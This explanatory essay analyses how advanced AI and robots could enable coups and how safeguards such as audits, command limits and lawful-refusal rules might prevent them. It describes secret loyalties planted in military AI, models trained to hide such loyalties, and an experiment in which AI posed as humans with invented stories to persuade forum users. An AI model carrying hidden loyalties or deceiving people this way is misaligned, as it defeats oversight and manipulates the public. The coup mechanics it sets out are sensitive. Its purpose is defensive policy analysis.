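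Davidson told AXRP that singular loyalty could be enough to seize power. Once an army's robots obeyed the head of state, he wouldn't need a brilliant strategy. Davidson finds it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough, and expects a leader who had it to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army and the government. He also expects AI to learn political planning later than coding, because a computer can check immediately whether a program works, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

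### Six routes to power

| Route | Most likely plotter | Needs automated forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command: military AI obeys one person | Head of state or general | Yes, already in service |
| Hidden loyalty in military AI | Head of an AI company | Yes, already in service |
| Hacking of military AI | Anyone with far better hacking tools | Yes, already in service |
| Secret build-up of a private force | Head of state, general or company head | Yes, but the plotter builds them |
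| Executive coup with AI help | Elected leader | No |
| Military coup with AI help | Senior officers | No |

Flawed command, hidden loyalty and hacking all require an army to have fielded autonomous weapons, but not to have replaced most of its soldiers. Hacking becomes more plausible if one company's AI has designed most of the weapons, because the weapons might then share weaknesses.

Hidden loyalty is technically the hardest route. Davidson points out that a test invented five years later could expose the plot if anyone had kept a copy of the model. An army would also run hundreds of specialised systems, so a company's model would have to plant its loyalty in all the important ones while military engineers checked the designs. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that a chief executive whose model was good at hiding its loyalty to him might worry that it was hiding other things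 too. Davidson replied that such training would teach the model to deceive but wouldn't give it a reason to turn on its maker. But he accepted that a company seriously worried about this would hesitate to put its AI in charge of weapons.

A secret build-up would avoid the army's checks, because the plotter would design and make the weapons himself. Forethought thinks AI could do this without workers who might expose the plan. Full secrecy would require factories that run without people, and those may not exist until late in the delay. Before then, a plotter could have people assemble ordinary drones without telling them what the drones were for, but he would still have to hide the purchases and the explosives.

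The two conventional routes don't require autonomous weapons. In Forethought's executive-coup scenario, a head of state takes over the country's AI development and reserves the best systems for himself. He uses them to help win landslide elections and find grounds to prosecute his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Human police could enforce every step as long as they kept obeying him.

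Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but calls this figure "very made up". He imagined perhaps two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a president or a company might try. The number is more useful as a sign of how seriously he takes the risk than as a forecast.

### How few robots a coup might take

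Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites seized power by force or the threat of force more than 200 times. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

Davidson's explanation comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, so in a crisis they mostly side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They might capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as proof that they agreed.

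Suppose an army has ten equally strong units, nine of which prefer the existing government, and each unit will back whichever side it thinks most of the others support. If the tenth unit occupies the capital and convinces the other nine that most of the army has joined it, all nine will back it. The nine would have won easily if they had been able to tell one another which side they preferred.

Three battalions of 800 soldiers would be less than a thousandth of a police and military force of three million. Replacing those soldiers one for one would take 2,400 robots, and factories already ship that many humanoids in about two weeks. Today's humanoids couldn't storm a ministry, but armed drones and wheeled robots might be able to seal one off. So a coup could become possible long before a state had enough robots to police its territory.

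The rest of the army would still have to stay out. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Whether they did nothing would depend on their designers. Robots wouldn't be afraid of backing the losing side, and they could count the rebels within seconds, so the usual bluff about how much support a coup has might fail. But human officers might give in to robots sooner than to human soldiers, because they couldn't hope that the robots would lose their nerve.

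Robots would help a coup most where no battalion would join it. Forethought argues that established democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. In a country where a few commanders are willing to rebel, a plotter could use their troops instead of robots.

### Ruling through people who could still refuse

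A leader who took power without robots would have to govern through the police, soldiers and officials already in place. AI could make them obey more reliably in several ways, some of which require only software.

#### Watching the enforcers

Officers who are thinking of disobeying need to find out who would join them, so a ruler has reason to monitor their conversations. In the past, that took too many people. If two million police each recorded an eight-hour shift, watching the recordings at normal speed would take another two million people, who would need monitoring themselves. AI could review everything, but a ruler would first have to record the police as closely as Hong Kong's cameras record the public. Forethought similarly points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws against opponents and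 leave supporters alone.

Surveillance works best against one disloyal officer at a time. The Tsar's commanders in Petrograd learned without cameras that the Volynsky regiment had mutinied, but they needed other soldiers willing to arrest it. Better surveillance might have identified the organisers the night before, but somebody would still have had to obey the order to detain them. False accusations from surveillance would also give loyal officers a reason to become disloyal.

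#### Giving orders by earpiece

AI could also replace the officers who pass a ruler's orders down to the soldiers. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through five officers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on. It reaches the soldiers only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. An AI system that spoke directly to the soldiers through earpieces would remove those five opportunities to refuse. It could also divide an operation so that few people understood it. One team might close a road and another cut off a building's phones, without either knowing that a third was on its way to arrest a judge.

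In Forethought's scenario for an AI-assisted military coup, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as capturing the radio station in earlier coups, except that each officer would hear the claim from a source he trusted.

Israeli analysts reportedly rushed through the targets recommended by Lavender, an AI system, which suggests that people in wartime may approve an AI's recommendations with little thought. But those targets were in enemy territory, and soldiers might think harder before shooting people from their own city.

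#### Replacing the civil service

Most civil servants work at desks, so a leader could replace them as soon as AGI arrived, without waiting for robots. This would remove people who can delay or refuse an improper order, or tell a journalist about it. Forethought is especially worried about AI in bodies that are supposed to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. Opponents couldn't solve the problem by getting good AI of their own because, as Davidson explains, their systems could analyse and advise but would have no legal authority to act.

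Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that people use their own judgement when they apply even a strict law. With AI officials, a government could audit an opposition newspaper, cancel its licence and freeze its bank account without sending anyone to its offices. But if the editors kept printing, someone would have to go and lock the building.

#### Changing people's minds

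If AI persuasion made a leader popular, he would have to give fewer orders that his officers wanted to refuse. Davidson told AXRP that one experiment on AI persuasion had surprised him. AI posed as people on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their views. It researched each user and invented a moving personal story to suit. As Davidson remembered it, the AI ranked near the top percentile for persuasiveness. Filan believed that the experiment came from the University of Zurich and that the researchers would not publish it, because the forum bans AI accounts that pretend to be human.

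Both men spoke from memory, and people who invite strangers to change their minds are presumably easier to persuade than most voters. An election campaign also lasts months, and the other side can answer. Persuasion would be much more dangerous if one group had the best AI to itself, as in Forethought's scenario.

### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

Binder points out that rulers also depend on their citizens' taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI that replaced workers would remove a government's financial reason to invest in people, leaving only the fear of losing power. Governments could then behave like oil states that have little to gain from building schools. Kulveit and colleagues add that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

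Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

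But Norway is one of the world's healthiest democracies, so a high share proves little by itself. Drago and Laine explain that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. AI income would therefore be most dangerous where courts and elections were already weak, or where a leader had weakened them before the money arrived.

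Autocracies vary too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that credible threats of revolt led some oil-rich rulers, including Oman's, to build welfare states.

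Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a ruler with advanced AI. He could spot nearly every serious plot, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising. He could also take back any concessions once the danger had passed. The timing of the drones matters because a ruler who had AI revenue but still relied on human soldiers could lose power in a revolt that the soldiers joined. He would therefore have the same reason as Oman's sultan to keep people reasonably content.

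AI revenue could also pay for loyalty. Paying two million enforcers an extra $100,000 each would cost $200 billion a year. Few governments could afford that today, but Forethought thinks advanced AI could bring in trillions. Kulveit and colleagues note that oil states already use their wealth to keep the army and other important groups loyal. Well-paid officers would have more to lose by changing sides, though money might not persuade them to shoot their neighbours.

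Citizens could still strike for as long as people had to do physical work, though Drago and Laine expect that leverage to shrink as robots improve.

People could lose power without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer and safer than today and still vote, but have less and less influence over what the government does. In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep even basic freedoms. AI in offices could bring about much of the milder outcome. The extreme one seems much harder to impose while the police are human, because they and their families would suffer from it too.

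### Would people let it happen?

As long as a ruler needs soldiers and police, they can refuse to cooperate. Davidson thinks American soldiers would give a president very little help in an executive coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. Even an AI system that wrote perfect speeches wouldn't change that quickly.

Power that a leader gained without force might also be easier to reverse. In Ghana, according to Davidson, a military government became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one, because the country couldn't function without the cooperation of the rest of society. But a leader who seems to have lost can also recover. In Venezuela, opponents jailed the head of state for a while, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat.

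In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues trace how each loss of human influence leads to the next but ignore the opposition that would form along the way. He also emphasises that people respond to what they expect. For example, if enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound.

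Singh's account of coups rests on the same idea, which could also apply to robots. Announcing that machines would replace soldiers in two years could provoke a mutiny, because soldiers might refuse orders while refusing still mattered. It could also prevent one, if soldiers decided that the ruler was bound to win and hurried to prove their loyalty.

Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt any single path, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and organise to stop it. They argue that companies would profit from replacing workers and could use the money to influence the government and public opinion. Still, they concede that the process isn't certain to succeed, and Jedlička is right that a strike wave or a split in the army could change its direction.

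Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. A plotter would have to persuade fewer people to take part, but developers could also program an army's software to limit who may command it, and those limits might be stricter than the customs that restrain generals today.

### Taking power, keeping it and making it permanent

An elected leader wouldn't need robots to seize power. Venezuela gradually became an autocracy without them, and AI could make the same process faster and harder to oppose. A military plotter would need a small automated force only if no human unit would join him.

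Keeping power would be harder without robots but far from impossible, since every dictatorship so far has relied on human enforcers. AI surveillance, loyal AI officials and generous pay would all improve a ruler's chances. These measures would mainly prevent small acts of disobedience from growing, and would be much less useful once much of the army had stopped obeying.

Robots matter most for making power permanent. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that enough enforcers change sides to bring a ruler down. He has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. If robots cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, his chance of lasting 50 years rises to 95%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out other ways a ruler can lose power, such as illness, war or a quarrel over succession. Forethought suggests that AI systems might go on pursuing his aims long after that. But human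 technicians could still strike, so making power nearly irreversible would also require an economy that ran without them.

A leader who seized power without robots soon after AGI arrived would control the budget, the arms factories and the rules on military AI. He could then order robots and decide whom they would obey. His opponents would have to remove him before the robots were ready, and a government that made robots its first priority might get them sooner than ordinary industry is forecast to.

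## The delay as time to build safeguards

Opponents would have to remove such a ruler before the machines were ready, and anyone hoping to prevent a seizure of power would have even less time. The stages described so far add up to rough timelines for two end points: a small loyal unit commanding drones, and a force that replaces most human enforcers. No forecaster has published the totals below. They are sums of assumed stage lengths, chosen to range from the fast forecasts towards Lee's much slower one.

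### From six months to 18 years

The drone unit needs no new hardware. Programmers write software that lets a few people direct many drones. Meanwhile, technicians fit existing drones with processors, and trials start when both groups have finished.

| Drone unit | Compressed | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Equipping the drones | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
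| Trials | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| **Time after AGI** | **6 months** | **18 months** | **4 years** |

The compressed case assumes that the drones are already in storage. The middle case allows a year to equip them, about as long as the Pentagon took to go from hundreds of drones to many thousands. The slow case allows two years, the time Replicator took to field only hundreds. All three cases assume that no narrow software can run such a unit before AGI exists.

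The larger force has about three million robots, enough to replace a large state's police and soldiers one for one. Work on software and hardware starts when AGI is reached. Factory build-up starts a year before the hardware design is finished, and testing starts a year before the factories have made enough robots.

| Force that replaces most enforcers | Compressed | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
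| Control software | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Hardware design | 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
| Factory build-up | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| Testing and fielding | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total without overlaps | 4.5 years | 11 years | 25 years |
| **Time after AGI, with overlaps** | **2 years** | **7 years** | **18 years** |

The middle and slow hardware figures reuse the example of a human-like hand that would take people 30 years to invent without AI. AI makes 90% of that work 100 times faster in the middle case and 70% of it 100 times faster in the slow case. The compressed case uses Binder's assumption that existing robot bodies are nearly good enough.

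All three cases start the factory build-up at 200,000 humanoids a year. People staff the factories, so the cases don't need a separate stage for robots that build robots. In the compressed case, output multiplies by 5.5 each year, the highest rate in Denain and Rivière's wartime comparison. A state that took almost all of the output would have 3.4 million robots after two years. In the middle case, output grows tenfold in three years and continues at that pace, and a state that took half would have 2.7 million robots after four years. In the slow case, output grows as fast as Soviet tank production did, and a state that took one robot in ten would have 2.8 million after seven years.

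In the compressed case, the ruler keeps the human officers for a year of testing while the robots gain experience. The slow case leaves time to show that robots cause less than one serious injury per 100 million hours.

With $H$, $F$ and $T$ for the years of hardware design, factory build-up and testing, the delay is

$$H + F + T - 2,$$

as long as the software is ready when testing starts. Going from the compressed case to the slow one adds 16 years, of which hardware accounts for eight, factories five and testing three. Slower software adds nothing. Even if developers couldn't begin the software until the hands were finished, only the compressed case would change, by six months.

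Hardware matters most because the ruler is waiting for robots that can make arrests. If the ruler instead kept a few tens of thousands of officers for arrests and used robots to guard, watch and patrol, hardware design might take only a year. That would cut the middle case to five years and the slow case to ten. If AI did not help at all with developing the robot's hand, the slow case would take 39 years.

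Depending on the case, the drone unit is ready 18 months, five and a half years or 14 years before the larger force. During that time, a plotter might have the machines to seize a capital but would still need people to police the country.

### Safeguards and their deadlines

Forethought recommends having its safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Combined with the timelines, this gives each safeguard a deadline, measured from the arrival of AGI.

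| Safeguard | Needed before | Compressed | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI does most AI research | Around AGI or earlier | Around AGI or earlier | Around AGI or earlier |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Developers finish the drone software | 2 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Legislative oversight | Drone trials start | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Limits on machines per commander | The drone unit is ready | 6 months | 18 months | 4 years |
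| Several independent suppliers | Robot factories start to expand | Immediately | 2 years | 8 years |
| People in key posts | The ruler can dismiss most enforcers | 2 years | 7 years | 18 years |

#### Audits

Forethought recommends that auditors examine AI models, their training data and the code used to train them. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a model. Audits need to be in place first because a disloyal AI system could pass its disloyalty on to the systems it designs. Once AI does most of the research, auditors may have no earlier system they can trust to help them. Audits could also fail because the company knows far more about its models than the auditors do.

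#### Refusing unlawful orders

Forethought would have developers write the rules into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and pay several independent groups to try to make the model break them. Governments could require this in their contracts. It is hard to decide who should judge whether an order is unlawful. If the AI obeys until a court rules, a coup could be over before the hearing, but if it relies on its own reading of the constitution, it has a veto over an elected government. A short list of forbidden acts, such as detaining judges or firing on unarmed crowds, would leave less to interpretation and be easier to test, but a clever plotter would look for orders the list didn't cover.

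A safeguard against malfunctions could also let people override a weapon's refusal to fire. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to comply with the law and to have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Manual control is sensible when a weapon malfunctions, but if a drone refused to fire on a crowd, an operator could use the same control to fire anyway. A control that could only stop the weapon would avoid this, though it might leave soldiers with weapons they couldn't use in an emergency.

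#### Command limits

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose a plot needs 2,400 machines and each commander may direct 200. The plotter then needs 12 commanders, and if each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 12 agree is $0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$. The limit is much weaker if the plotter can appoint the commanders. It also does little against a head of state, who can give all the commanders the same order, unless they or the machines can refuse it.

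#### Independent suppliers

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several companies. Whether this helps depends on what the loyal machines do during a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its machines. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two have done so is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single supplier, but the chance that at least one has is 27%. If one disloyal group could take over while the rest stood by, as Davidson fears, buying from three suppliers would make a coup more likely. The loyal machines would therefore need standing instructions to defend the constitutional government, and those instructions could be misused too. Suppliers may also build on the same underlying model, in which case their risks aren't independent.

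#### Oversight

Legislators can't supervise systems they don't understand, so Forethought recommends building technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive. Developers would have to share what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. The Senate draft would require military systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The same year's request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Oversight can fail even while the law requiring it stays in place if the number of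 weapons grows much faster than the number of people checking them.

#### People in key posts

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to keep control over the use of force. It is mainly concerned with war, but the same requirement could preserve a check on a ruler at home. If a law required one operator for every 20 machines instead of one for every 200, ten times as many people could refuse orders. This safeguard has the latest deadline and is the only one that already exists, because people fill these posts today. It could disappear gradually as the government replaced a few more of them with each budget, or survive in name only if the ruler filled the posts with loyalists who approved everything.

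Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they would still help because no leader could remove all of them alone, and because some leaders would never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. The first reason is strongest where courts and legislatures are still independent. A leader who already controlled them could change the rules before the robots arrived.

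### Policy at the end of 2026

#### The UN talks

The main international talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years working out an agreement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will recommend whether that agreement should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

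Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is broad. According to the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. But The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The convention under which the talks are held makes decisions by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language again in November.

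Even a strong treaty might not reach robot police. The convention covers armed conflict, and its first article, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A loyal unit that flew its drones remotely might also fall outside the rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to a person, so it isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon. The treaty could still slow the spread of the technology. The Red Cross wants it to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. If it did, companies would have less reason to develop these machines because they couldn't sell them to armies.

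#### American law and the White House accord

The Senate's draft defence bill might put some limits into American law sooner, but it largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that congressional leaders were still negotiating the final text in late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. Many limits on police are still agency policies. For example, the Department of Homeland Security bans arrests based solely on AI, but its AI chief can now waive the ban.

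On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors could help find hidden loyalties, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could ignore an auditor's findings without breaking the law.

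#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department has already tested whether a supplier can limit how a government uses its AI. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which stopped contractors from using its technology in their work for the department.

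The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one as illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person" and so doesn't require hostile intent. The majority also found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

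That reasoning could be a problem for any AI that refuses orders. If a developer built an AI to refuse to fire on protesters, a government might call it a supply-chain risk because it could interfere with an operation that the government considers lawful. The ruling doesn't go that far, since it concerned a refusal to accept a particular contract term. It also may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

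Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, as Lin acknowledged. If it bought only from companies that accept every lawful use, it could have several suppliers, none of which set limits. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's ruling but thinks the public shouldn't have to rely on companies for protection. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that Congress should restrict surveillance by law. A law would bind every supplier without depending on the judgement of unelected company executives, and a president couldn't remove it by changing a contract.

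### Is the time usable?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave every problem for superintelligent AI to solve later, because some problems will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are also feasible only if people start before the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse list precedents, time lags and the "veil of ignorance" among the reasons that opportunities close early.

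All three apply to robot enforcers. The courts are setting a precedent on whether suppliers may restrict military AI years before anyone has robot police. Time lags are obvious in the UN talks, which have already lasted more than a decade. Behind the veil of ignorance, no one knows who will end up with power. Forethought argues that this gives even powerful leaders good reason to support safeguards, since a rival might gain control. Once it is clear who will command the robots, that person has much less reason to support them.

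Human institutions would also have to keep up with faster technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of technological progress at the normal pace while being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, the two years set aside for the UN talks would bring 20 years' worth of new technology. AI could help officials draft and analyse rules, but it couldn't make rival governments build trust ten times faster.

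The start of the interval may also go unnoticed. Experts will probably disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, and a company may use it internally for months before selling it. Suppose a government takes a year to recognise that AGI has arrived, two years to agree on rules and one more to write them into contracts. The rules then take effect four years after AGI. In the compressed case, that is two years after the large robot force is ready. In the middle case, it is three years before that force is ready but two and a half years after the drone unit is. Only in the slow case do the rules take effect in time for both, and only just in time for the drone unit.

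Contracts for AI in offices and drones could raise the question of who military AI must obey before robots are in use. If governments set rules on this while buying those systems, the rules could carry over to robots. This is an advantage of gradual automation, but bad rules would carry over just as easily.

Rivalry between countries would leave less time. Forethought expects military competition to encourage rushed deployment. In the middle case, a government that feared a rival might take all the robots instead of half and cut testing from two years to one. Its force would be ready after about five years instead of seven. The government could make those choices without planning a dictatorship, because every step could look like ordinary defence policy.

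### Plan A as a way to gain time

Plan A, the deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, would allow more time to build safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then set a limit on AI ability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence would arrive only in 2040. The monitoring technology that inspectors need would take a year or two to get ready, so work on it would have to start before the deal.

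The post argues that a pause couldn't last for many decades. Its writer contributed small parts of the scenario but gives only his own views. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The project estimates that inspectors could miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using them might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make it possible to train dangerous AI on hardware that is easier to hide.

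Plan A would delay superintelligence much more than AGI. In the scenario, AI can do most office jobs by about 2033. Adding the middle case's seven years gives a robot force in 2040, and the scenario's enormous economic growth could bring that date forward. For robot enforcers, the plan's limits on robot production may therefore matter more than its limits on chips. The American and Chinese governments would confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so inspectors might notice a country building millions of robots. But the deal is meant to stop either country from overpowering the other, so China might not object to American robots that could only police Americans, and the United States might accept the same in China.

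The plan includes a safeguard against coups. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI is trustworthy, governments would give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and unelected leaders would keep making everyday policy, but the AI would refuse to help a leader who tried to seize power, providing the check that human enforcers provide now. Its success would depend on decisions made during the 2030s about whose orders the AI should follow.

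A commenter on the project's announcement thought the plan overlooked a more likely political response, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The commenter pointed to the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. According to MeriTalk, Hegseth proposed using that law to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, and days later he designated the company a risk. A takeover could make negotiating with China easier, but it would also put the most advanced AI under the executive branch. Forethought advises governments to avoid such centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any centralised project from the start.
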